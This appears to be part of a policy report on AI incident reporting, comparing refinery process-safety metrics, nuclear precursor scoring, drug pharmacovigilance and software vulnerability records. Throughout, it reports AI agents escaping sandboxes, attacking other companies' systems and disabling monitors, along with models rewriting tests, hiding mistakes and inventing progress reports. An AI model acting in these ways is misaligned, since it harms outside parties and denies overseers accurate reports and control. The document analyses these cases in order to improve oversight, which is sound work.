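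Eight months earlier, managers had told a visiting executive that the refinery's injury rate was the "best ever". But the number of incidents in which material escaped from its pipes or vessels had risen by 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these incidents but did not use them to manage the refinery. The injury rate was the only safety measure in one of its bonus schemes for 2003 and 2004.

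In 2004, a BP programme in which people watched colleagues at work and noted unsafe behaviour produced 48,000 observations, but it did not typically examine equipment or management systems. Many reports about one kind of hazard can make people in an organisation feel well informed about another.

After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable *process safety* at its five US refineries. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions through measures such as sound equipment, working alarms and trained staff. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. The panel stressed that the two kinds of hazard have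 different causes.

The panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, so its finding concerns how BP judged its own safety. But CSB, which did investigate the cause, also concluded that the low injury rate had been misleading. Three of BP's process safety engineers, including the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City, had already warned in a 2004 article that counts of days off work were a poor guide to process safety. The article was about earlier incidents at a Scottish refinery.

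The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, made a similar mistake. It focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and CSB found that this had reduced OSHA's attention to rarer catastrophes. An AI regulator that chose which developers to inspect by counting injured users could make the same mistake.

The small events that warned of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery were of the same type as the explosion. In the years before it, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated these events.

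Some of the warnings were also individual harms. In September 2004, hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally, as they opened a pipe. They believed they had isolated it, but one valve was leaking, another hid the leak, and the pipe had no means of checking that it was isolated. The CSB classes this as a process safety incident, but managers that autumn presented the refinery's problems mainly as workers breaking rules and tolerating risk. What had failed was more informative about the risk of a larger accident than the number of victims.

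The refinery also had organisational problems that could contribute to almost any accident, including deep budget cuts and workers who feared retaliation for reporting hazards. The CSB notes that disasters with very different technical causes often have similar organisational causes. This is consistent with a weaker version of Heinrich's theory, in which a badly run company may have more accidents of every kind. But the injury rate at Texas City did not show that the refinery was badly run, because managers could lower it through campaigns about workers' behaviour while the equipment continued to deteriorate.

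### Separate indicators for refineries

In 2007 the investigators recommended a national standard for measuring process safety. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that oil and chemical companies typically tracked slips, trips and falls. BP already had some useful data on process safety but did not use it systematically.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published the standard in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts events and warning signs into four tiers. API (2026) describes Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use because they differ between sites. The AI counterparts in the table are illustrations and not part of the standard.

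| Tier | What it covers | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material or energy with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a large release | Agents break into another company's systems |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences | An agent leaves its sandbox and causes minor disruption |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of Tiers 1 and 2 | A monitor stops an agent as it tries to leave |
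| 4 | The performance of safety routines and management | The share of alerts that staff review on time |

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, publishes a matching guide, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). It counts some individual injuries as process safety events, depending on what caused them. A worker's fall from a ladder counts if a chemical release caused it, but not merely because it happened beside a chemical tank.

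The four tiers still look like Heinrich's triangle, with many small events below a few large ones. Unlike Heinrich's, they all concern one family of hazards, so the small events are more likely to share causes with the large ones. CCPS describes Tier 2 events as potential precursors of more serious ones because they reveal weaknesses in the layers of protection.

Severity still matters within Tier 1. Companies give each event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each category of harm that applies, including injuries, fire damage and effects on the community. One employee's death scores 9 points for human harm, and several deaths score 27. Companies assign these points only after a separate test has established that the event concerns process safety. An AI incident reporting scheme could likewise test whether an event is a precursor before grading the harm it caused.

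The standard also illustrates two problems that AI schemes would face. First, changing a definition can create a false trend. In 2021 the standard downgraded releases of corrosive chemicals, so companies could report fewer events without spilling any less. Second, companies keep Tier 3 and 4 data internal, so the public sees the least of the evidence that is most useful for prevention. A public scheme that collected only the AI counterparts of Tiers 1 and 2 would record an agent's escape but not the attempts that a monitor had stopped.

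### How nuclear regulators score a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely each event was to end in an accident, which goes further than sorting events into tiers. An expert committee urged the agency in 1978 to study potential precursors. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

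Nuclear plants must report certain faults and unplanned shutdowns. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers at a national laboratory first compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and screen out about 85%. Analysts then examine the rest, using a computer model of the particular plant where necessary.

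The model contains sequences of failures that could lead to *core damage*, meaning serious overheating of the reactor's fuel. The analysts enter the failures that really happened and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They use one of two measures:

- For an event that could start an accident, such as a sudden shutdown, they calculate the *conditional core damage probability*: P(core damage, given that the event happened).
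- For faulty equipment without such an event, they calculate the *increase in core damage probability*: P(core damage with the fault) − P(core damage without it), over the time the fault lasted.

If both measures apply, the NRC uses the higher result. An event that scores at least one in a million is generally a precursor, although the NRC sets a higher threshold for some shutdowns to exclude routine ones. An event that scores at least one in a thousand is a *significant precursor*, which the agency reports to Congress.

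A hypothetical plant has two emergency generators, and one is broken for a month. During that month, the plant has a 1 in 500 chance of losing outside power, a 1 in 20 chance that the other generator also fails and a 1 in 10 chance that operators can't restore power in time. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. With both generators in service, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing, the chance would have been 1 in 2 million. The increase is about 9.5 in a million, so the broken generator is a precursor but far from a significant one.

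Suppose the generator broke because of contaminated fuel, and the second generator uses the same fuel. If the second generator's chance of failing is then 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 20, the chance of core damage rises to 1 in 10,000. The same fault is about ten times as serious because the two generators share a cause of failure.

The most recent significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Workers found cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle had failed, cooling water could have escaped, and the emergency system would have had to collect it in a sump and pump it back. Further checks found that debris might have clogged the sump and that the pumps might have deteriorated. The analysts assessed these problems together, although the plant had discovered them on different dates, and estimated that they raised the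 probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

No accident had happened at Davis-Besse, but its score was clearly higher than those of ordinary precursors. An earlier NRC report counted 149 precursors in the preceding decade, and none since Davis-Besse had reached a score of one in a thousand.

The accuracy of these scores depends on the models used to calculate them. NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and most still leave out internal fires and floods, which analysts have to assess separately. The programme also excludes reports about security.

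### What an AI equivalent would need

To score an AI event in the same way, analysts would need to describe precisely the disaster they want to prevent, the sequences of events that could lead to it and the safeguards along each sequence. They would also need evidence of how often each safeguard fails. No comparable accident model exists for AI.

Core damage is one physical state of a nuclear reactor, which engineers understand well. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, could be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the loss of control over a model, each with its own sequence of events. A nuclear plant also runs for decades with much the same equipment, and its staff regularly test the generators and pumps, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, and evidence of how the old model behaved may not apply to the new one.

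Safeguards against an AI agent may also fail together. In the generator example, bad fuel could disable both machines by accident, but an agent working on a task can actively search for a way around every restriction. If thousands of copies of the same model are running, they may all find the same weakness.

Scoring an incident like the Hugging Face attack would involve a lot of guesswork. To estimate the chance that it could have led to mass harm, analysts would have to judge how likely the agents were to choose a more dangerous target, how likely they were to break into it, and how likely people were to fail to stop them in time. If the highest plausible figure for each judgement is ten times the lowest, the highest overall estimate is a thousand times the lowest. The NRC's two cut-offs are also a factor of a thousand apart, so one competent team could call the attack a minor precursor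 and another could call it a significant one.

Some parts of the nuclear method would work without a full model. The NRC's first screening uses a list of observable events, and an AI agency could now write a list that includes an agent reaching a forbidden network, a monitor stopping, or a shutdown command failing. Nuclear analysts also search up to a year of a plant's other reports for faults that overlapped in time. A similar search of OpenAI's records in the summer of 2026 could have linked the wiki and the company's internal message board. That search would have required all of the developer's precursor reports in one place, but not reports of individual harms such as benefit refusals.

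### Evidence from ordinary chatbot use

OpenAI has tested whether users' reactions can help it find misbehaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

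The violations Sheahan describes are everyday failures. ChatGPT insisted on the wrong location for an earthquake that a user had just felt. It wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. It said it would work on a task in the background, gave delivery times, and hours later said it could not do the work.

A doubled likelihood helps in deciding where to look, but it is a weak screen by itself. Suppose 1% of ordinary conversations contain a violation and 2% of worsening ones do. Someone who checked only the worsening conversations would find no violation in 98% of them. If one conversation in 20 worsened, that person would also miss about 90% of all violations, because most would be in the much larger group where the user's mood stayed the same.

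The finding links unhappy users to broken rules, but it does not link minor violations to catastrophic ones. Sheahan does not test whether a model that invents progress reports is also more likely to sabotage its monitoring, and Texas City is a reason not to assume that it is. A developer could reduce complaints by making its chatbot more accurate and pleasant without making its agents any easier to contain.

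The method can still find problems that nobody had thought to test for, including some that users did not notice. More capable judging models were better at spotting real violations and avoiding false alarms. Everyday conversations could become a better source of warnings as these models improve, at least for behaviour that appears in them.

### Which AI hazards share causes with everyday failures

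The case for a common cause is strongest for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. A coding assistant might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes, which wastes a few hours of the user's time but puts nobody in danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to satisfy a grader. Training that rewards apparent success could produce both kinds of behaviour. A rise in complaints about rigged tests would be a good reason to examine how the same model acts when it has more freedom.

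Deception probably belongs in the same group. The chatbot that invented progress on a user's task resembles the OpenAI models that concealed mistakes and made up missing data during training. In each case the model hid a failure from someone who was relying on its work. If the cause is a general tendency to make work look finished, small lies to users are evidence about more serious deception. But the resemblance could be superficial. A chatbot may promise background work because it misunderstands what it can do, whereas an agent that disables its monitor must have worked out what the monitor does. Developers could check whether models that mislead users more often also deceive their overseers more often in controlled tests.

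Help with weapons is different because the danger comes from a model working well for the wrong person. Someone who gets usable instructions for making a pathogen has no reason to complain, and their mood may improve during the conversation. Complaints about wrong answers could even fall as the danger grows, since a model that makes fewer mistakes in chemistry is more useful to both students and poisoners. Everyday reports may still expose weak refusals. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT first advised a user against asking another person for money, then wrote a polished request for a gift card that could have been part of a romance scam. If persistent users can get a model to help with scams, they might also get it to help with weapons, and testers could check that directly.

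Reports from the public are even less likely to warn that a model's weights will be stolen. A thief might use an employee's password or bribe someone with access, and the chatbot's users would notice no change. The relevant warning signs are failed logins, unusual downloads and staff with more access than they need. The exception is a model that copies out its own weights, which would be more like an agent leaving its sandbox.

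Many individual harms have causes that are specific to one system. Michigan's eligibility software did not register Marie Noon's disability, and a similar fault could cause thousands of other applicants to be refused. Her case is good evidence of a possible aggregate harm, but almost no evidence about whether a frontier model will evade its monitors.

Cases in which a chatbot encourages self-harm are harder to classify. If the model does so because its training rewarded it for agreeing with people, the same training might make it help a user plan an attack. If it fails to recognise that someone is in distress, the case is weaker evidence of wider danger. The harm to the user could be identical either way, so an analyst would need the conversation, and probably further tests on the same model, to identify the cause.

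## How drug and device regulators find signals in pooled reports

When a patient on a new medicine develops liver failure, the medicine may have caused it or the patient may have fallen ill anyway. One case can rarely show which. Drug regulators therefore collect millions of reports and look for events reported unusually often with a particular medicine. This work, known as *pharmacovigilance*, is a good way to test what pooling reports of individual harms can reveal and how reports of familiar problems can hide a new one.

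### From a patient to the regulator

Suppose a woman in the US starts taking a new migraine drug, and three weeks later her skin turns yellow. Her doctor finds that her liver is failing and sends her to hospital. Either of them can report this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, or to the manufacturer. Neither has to, but the manufacturer must tell the FDA what it learns.

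The US regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". If a patient develops liver failure, for example, the doctor doesn't have to prove that the drug caused it, and the company can file a report while denying that it did. The report includes the dose, the lot number and any other medicines the patient was taking. It also records whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned if the patient restarted it, which can help show whether the drug was the cause.

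Two tests determine how fast the company must report:

- **Seriousness:** An event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It can also qualify if doctors may have to intervene to prevent one of these outcomes.
- **Expectedness:** An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, liver failure is still unexpected.

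If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of hearing about it. The company must also investigate and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it. Other events go into a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. The periodic report still contains a separate record of each case, so the FDA gets the less urgent cases later but in similar detail. In the EU, the deadline depends only on seriousness, with 15 days for serious cases and 90 days for the rest.

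The US definition of a serious reaction includes some near misses. A reaction can count as serious if emergency treatment kept the patient out of hospital, but a mild reaction that would have been fatal in a more severe form does not count as life-threatening. The AI Incident Reporting Act would do roughly the opposite, because its near-miss clause covers disasters that only luck prevented.

The expectedness test puts known harms on the slower route, even when they become more common. FDA used to require fast reports when a known reaction became more frequent, but revoked the rule in 1997. Analysts now have to find such increases in the pooled data.

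### The size of the databases

Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports in the US drug database on 11 March 2026. About 2.08 million of them arrived in 2025, and late reports will raise that figure. Consumers and other people outside the health professions filed 48% of the total. Many reports are incomplete, and 38.5% don't give the patient's age.

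The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the EU's equivalent, EudraVigilance. At the end of 2025 it held 31.2 million reports describing about 17.9 million cases, since one case can produce an initial report and several updates, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Both databases accept reports of events from abroad, so many cases are probably in both.

Databases of this size need constant cleaning. If a patient, a hospital and a manufacturer all report the same liver failure, one case can look like three. In 2025 EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates. It also recoded 84,358 names of medicines and ingredients so that analysts could tell which reports concerned the same product.

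The US FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. In March 2026 it launched a single platform for storing and searching reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and planned to add medical devices by the end of May. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says the platform will also handle consumer complaints, reports of misconduct and whistleblower submissions. Reporting duties still differ by product, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies have to submit.

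### The proportional reporting ratio

A regulator knows how many people reported liver failure on a migraine drug, but usually not how many people took it. Twelve reports could come from a thousand users or from a million. Analysts therefore compare the drug's reports with reports on other drugs, an approach called *disproportionality analysis*.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, used British reports to develop one of the standard measures. The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, is:

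PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the event) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose the database has 400 reports on the migraine drug, and 12 of them (3%) mention liver failure. Of the 20,000 reports on all other drugs, 100 (0.5%) mention it. The PRR is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, so liver failure is six times as common among reports on this drug as among reports on the others.

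A high ratio can arise by chance when the numbers are small, so analysts add other conditions. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, applied a common rule that flags a drug and an event if all of these are true:

- the PRR is at least 2
- the chi-squared statistic is at least 4
- there are at least three cases

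*Chi-squared* measures how far the actual counts are from those we would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance just under 5% of the time, and 5% is the usual cut-off. In the example, we would expect about two reports of liver failure on the migraine drug, but there are 12. This gives a chi-squared of about 45, well above 4.

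Some analysts use a different rule. A study registered with EMA required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The migraine drug's interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.8, so it passes this test too.

Analysts use the PRR to decide which combinations of drug and event to examine first. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. The ratio may be high because doctors give the drug to patients who already have liver disease, or because a news story prompted people to report this reaction.

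### How familiar reports hide a new signal

The ratio depends on every other report in the database. Suppose a second drug is well known to cause liver failure, and 500 of its 600 reports mention it. With these reports added, the comparison group contains 600 mentions of liver failure among 20,600 reports, or about 2.9%. The migraine drug's ratio falls to 1.03 and the rule no longer flags it, although its own 12 reports of liver failure have not changed.

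This effect is called *masking*. An analyst can undo it by leaving the second drug out of the comparison, which restores the ratio to 6.

Reports of a drug's known side effects can also hide a new one. If 2,000 more people report that the migraine drug made them feel sick, the 12 cases of liver failure become 0.5% of its reports, and the ratio falls to 1.

| Reports in the pool | Liver failure on the migraine drug | Liver failure on other drugs | PRR |
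|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 12 of 400 (3%) | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) | 6 |
| With the notorious drug added | 12 of 400 (3%) | 600 of 20,600 (2.9%) | 1.03 |
| With 2,000 nausea reports on the migraine drug added instead | 12 of 2,400 (0.5%) | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) | 1 |

The Covid-19 vaccination campaign caused masking on a large scale. Montes-Grajales and her co-authors studied VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, where reports about Covid vaccines alone made up almost half of all new reports in 2021. They found that, for the 25 events whose share of reports had risen most, the vaccine reports hid an average of 40% of VigiBase's statistical signals. No signals were hidden in the US drug database, because the US had kept vaccine reports in a separate database since 1990.

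The effect could hide serious reactions. Across the three databases in the study, the rule flagged 190 drugs for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, when analysts included the vaccine reports and 280 when they left them out.

But a pooled database can still avoid much of the harm from masking if its records let analysts separate the different kinds of report. When analysts removed the vaccine-only reports, the number of signals returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level. They could do this because each report named the product.

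Masking also affected only certain events, and the total number of signals across all 919 events in the study did not fall. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* describes serious masking as uncommon in large databases and mainly a problem for events that people rarely report. A lost signal is not always a missed side effect, since many of the drugs that the rule flags for an event turn out not to cause it.

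### Events that bypass the statistics

Some events are too serious for regulators to wait for a pattern. EMA keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the list has 62 items, including blindness, liver failure, pancreatitis and anaphylactic shock (a life-threatening allergic reaction).

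EMA's *Signal management* explains that regulators use the list to pick out reports for special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". If only two patients on the migraine drug had developed liver failure, their reports would not meet the three-case rule, but a reviewer could still examine both because liver failure is on the list.

The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. Heart attacks are serious, but they are so common that one heart attack in a patient taking a medicine is weak evidence that the medicine caused it. A single report is stronger evidence when the event rarely happens without a drug causing it.

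EMA's list of designated events is a safety net and is not meant to cover everything worth detecting. It also doesn't guarantee a fast response. Signals about designated events have usually rested on a dozen or more reports and have not become public noticeably sooner than other signals. Complete reports seem to make more difference, since signals based on well-documented cases have tended to become public years earlier than those based on poorly documented ones.

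### Missing reports and publicity

Most side effects never reach a regulator. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

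Under-reporting distorts the PRR when people are more likely to report some reactions than others. If people instead report only 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug, each reaction's share of a drug's reports stays the same, and so does the PRR.

Publicity is one cause of such differences. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* also mentions lawsuits, regulators' actions and companies' patient support programmes. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* distinguishes the *notoriety effect*, in which attention to an event produces more reports of it, from the *ripple effect*, in which reports also rise for similar drugs.

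New Zealand had an extreme case after the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine changed its tablets in 2007. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the change attracted heavy media coverage. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie reported in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (2009) that the authorities received 14 reports about the medicine in the previous 30 years and more than 1,400 in the next 18 months.

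A sudden surge in reports also takes up reviewers' time. The Dutch centre for drug safety normally receives about 30,000 reports a year. According to *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness*, it had received more than 233,000 reports on Covid vaccines by May 2023, nearly eight years' worth at the normal rate. Fewer than 3% of the reports after any dose described a serious outcome. The surge reflected the large number of people vaccinated as well as public attention.

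### How often reports lead to action

Regulators dismiss most of the possible signals they examine. In 2025 EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two-thirds of which came from screening EudraVigilance. By the end of the year they had closed 894, were monitoring 99 and were still evaluating 175. The other 33, or 2.7%, went to the EU's drug safety committee.

The committee assessed 60 signals that year, including 27 from national regulators. It recommended changing the information for patients and doctors in 26 cases and decided that routine monitoring was enough in 12. Most of the rest were still open at the end of the year. One signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a chikungunya vaccine, led to a full EU review of the vaccine.

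This yield is small compared with the 1.8 million reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025, but a change to a label can protect everyone who takes the medicine. About 85% of the 60 signals drew on EudraVigilance data. Reports from doctors and patients have also contributed to stronger measures. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two-thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009, which included prominent warnings and withdrawals from the market, relied on such reports.

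Having more people search the same database does not necessarily help. From 2018 to 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies screened EudraVigilance for signals about some of their own medicines. They sent regulators 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one led to a confirmed signal. The EU has since stopped requiring these notifications.

Academic researchers can search public databases too, but their findings are often not followed up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected new side effects of 24 drugs and found none that confirmed any of them. Hardly anyone had checked, so some of the 56 may still be real. The same could easily happen with an AI incident database if it published statistical patterns and nobody had the job of investigating them.

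### Device malfunctions outside the public database

Under the FDA's *alternative summary reporting* programme, which began in the late 1990s, some medical device makers could send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each one. They still had to report deaths individually. The summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the public database of device reports.

The programme had a reasonable purpose. If a device often fails in a way that everyone understands, reviewers learn little from the thousandth report, and reading it leaves them less time for unusual cases. The programme could also have reduced masking, since fewer familiar reports would have entered the main pool.

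But doctors and researchers who searched MAUDE did not know how much was missing. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, reported that the programme had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. These included failures of surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions.

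After a stapler locked during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing useful. He then surveyed other surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told the reporters that he had been unaware of the programme.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published more than 5 million of the old reports. That March, it had counted about 41,000 reports on staplers since 2011. In May, its count rose to about 110,000 when it included the summaries and several more months of data. In 2021, it placed staplers for internal use under stricter regulation.

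These events are better evidence against secrecy than against separate channels. The FDA had the summaries, so the programme mainly deprived outsiders of the evidence they needed to question the agency's judgement. No comparable device had public reports, so it is hard to say how much sooner the FDA would have acted if these reports had been public. A newer programme still allows makers to summarise certain malfunctions, but their summaries go into the public MAUDE database. Regulators can therefore save reviewers' time without hiding the size of a problem.

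### What transfers to AI

Statistical screening could work for some individual harms from AI. Suppose an agency receives 400 complaints about one state's benefits software, and 12 report that it ignored a disability. If only 100 of 20,000 complaints about other systems report the same problem, the proportion is six times as high for the benefits software, the same ratio as for the migraine drug. The monthly calls to Marie Noon's lawyer alone could provide three cases within two months.

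To calculate such a ratio, analysts need to know which reports concern the same product. A migraine tablet has a name, a strength and a lot number, and its ingredients stay the same. But "ChatGPT" can mean several models, and the developer may change their instructions, tools or safety filters without changing the name. If a faulty version was in use for only two weeks, reports about it may go unnoticed among thousands about other versions. Users rarely know which version they had, so developers would have to add it from their own records.

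The events also have to be comparable. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary so that reports of the same reaction get the same term. People describe harm from AI in many ways, and AI incident databases use different definitions of an incident.

It is also unclear what would count as one case. In pharmacovigilance, a case concerns one patient. The posts that OpenAI's agents made on the German wiki could count as one incident or thousands. Counting every post would make coordination between agents look like a common problem, while counting the whole episode once would leave it below the three-case minimum.

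Masking could be worse for AI than for drugs, because a few companies supply most chatbots. If most reports in a pool concern ChatGPT, other products' ratios will largely measure how they differ from it. A flaw common to all major chatbots would be even harder to detect, because no product would have an unusual share of the reports. Analysts would need to compare the number of harmful conversations with total use, or test the models directly.

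Publicity could also distort the figures. After a widely reported lawsuit over a suicide, more families may look through a relative's conversations and report what they find. Reports would rise even if the chatbot had not changed.

For catastrophic precursors, statistics are usually unnecessary as well as impractical. Analysts compare reports across drugs because patients also fall ill for other reasons. But if a developer's logs show an AI agent breaking into another company's servers, the agent's involvement is clear without a comparison group. It is harder to predict what the agent might do next, and a reporting ratio cannot be used for that.

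Designated medical events are a better model for precursors. If AI had a similar list, a single report of an agent disabling its monitor would be enough to prompt specialist review. Such an event meets EMA's main criteria because it is serious in itself and an AI system is nearly always the cause. Chatbot-related suicides are more like heart attacks in patients taking a drug. They are extremely serious, but some chatbot users would be suicidal anyway, so one death reveals less about the model unless investigators can read the conversations.

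The expectedness test would work badly for precursors. An AI developer could argue that a sandbox escape is "expected" because the model's documentation mentioned earlier escapes. Doctors and patients can use a drug label to decide whether a medicine is worth its known risks, but the people an escaped agent might harm have made no such choice. Repeated escapes would also suggest that the developer's fixes had not worked.

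A list or the PRR would probably not have picked out the German wiki case. Few people would have thought to list such an event before 2026, and there were no earlier cases to compare it with. Somebody would have had to read the report and notice that the event was strange, which is more likely if the reader has time and knows how agents normally behave.

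## How cybersecurity separates vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

Drug regulators pool every kind of adverse reaction and then use statistics, or a list of especially serious events, to decide what to examine. Cybersecurity specialists instead keep separate records of *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws in a product that an attacker could use, and *incidents*, which are attacks and failures that affected a particular organisation. A vulnerability is a type of hazard, so security teams have decades of experience recording dangers before anyone is hurt.

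### Why a flaw and a breach go to different people

Suppose a hospital's remote-login software has a flaw that lets outsiders in without a password. Only the company that wrote the software can fix the flaw, and all its customers need the fix. If a gang uses the flaw to lock the hospital's records, the hospital has to restore its systems, keep treating patients and perhaps tell them that strangers have read their files. The software company can't do any of this for the hospital.

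Secrecy also works differently for flaws and breaches. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists shows attackers how to get in, so researchers keep it confidential for a while and then publish the details. A hospital may want to keep the details of a breach confidential permanently, because they include private information and could help someone sue. The number of flaws also doesn't match the number of breaches, since one flaw can lead to thousands of breaches or to none.

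### From a software flaw to a public identifier

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text. Alibaba reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j.

This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the maintainer first, and both keep the flaw confidential until a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. Even a fast response can be too late. For example, attackers were using the Log4j flaw by about 1 December, more than a week before it became public.

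The flaw received the identifier CVE-2021-44228 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue funded by the US government. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software companies, assign the identifiers. A flaw can be listed even if it has harmed no one, and its identifier lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. AI incident databases have no equivalent, which is one reason the German wiki could appear three times in the OECD's monitor.

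Analysts then score how severe the flaw is, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is:

Score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

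C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (an attacker can read data), integrity (an attacker can change it) and availability (an attacker can make the system unusable). Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one. If the hospital's login flaw gives an attacker full control, all three are 0.56 and the impact is about 5.9. If anyone on the internet can easily use the flaw without an account or a victim's help, exploitability is about 3.9 and the total score is 9.8. If the attacker has to touch the machine instead, exploitability falls to 0.9 and the total score to 6.8.

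The Log4j flaw scored the maximum of 10, but the score measures how easy and damaging an attack would be, not whether anyone is carrying one out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. CISA added the Log4j flaw on 10 December 2021. The list contains well under 1% of all CVEs, and federal civilian agencies must deal with each entry by a deadline.

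This list connects the two sets of records by using evidence from breaches to show which of the many known flaws are urgent. The people who handle breaches still work separately from those who handle flaws.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

A bare CVE entry is little use to most organisations, which need a severity score and a list of affected products to tell whether they have a problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, adds these details in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST says it used to aim to analyse every CVE but will now analyse only those that meet certain criteria.

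NIST couldn't keep up with the number of vulnerabilities submitted to it. It analysed roughly 42,000 in 2025, but submissions had risen by more than 260% in recent years, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the backlog had been building since early 2024. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that it was still growing (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*).

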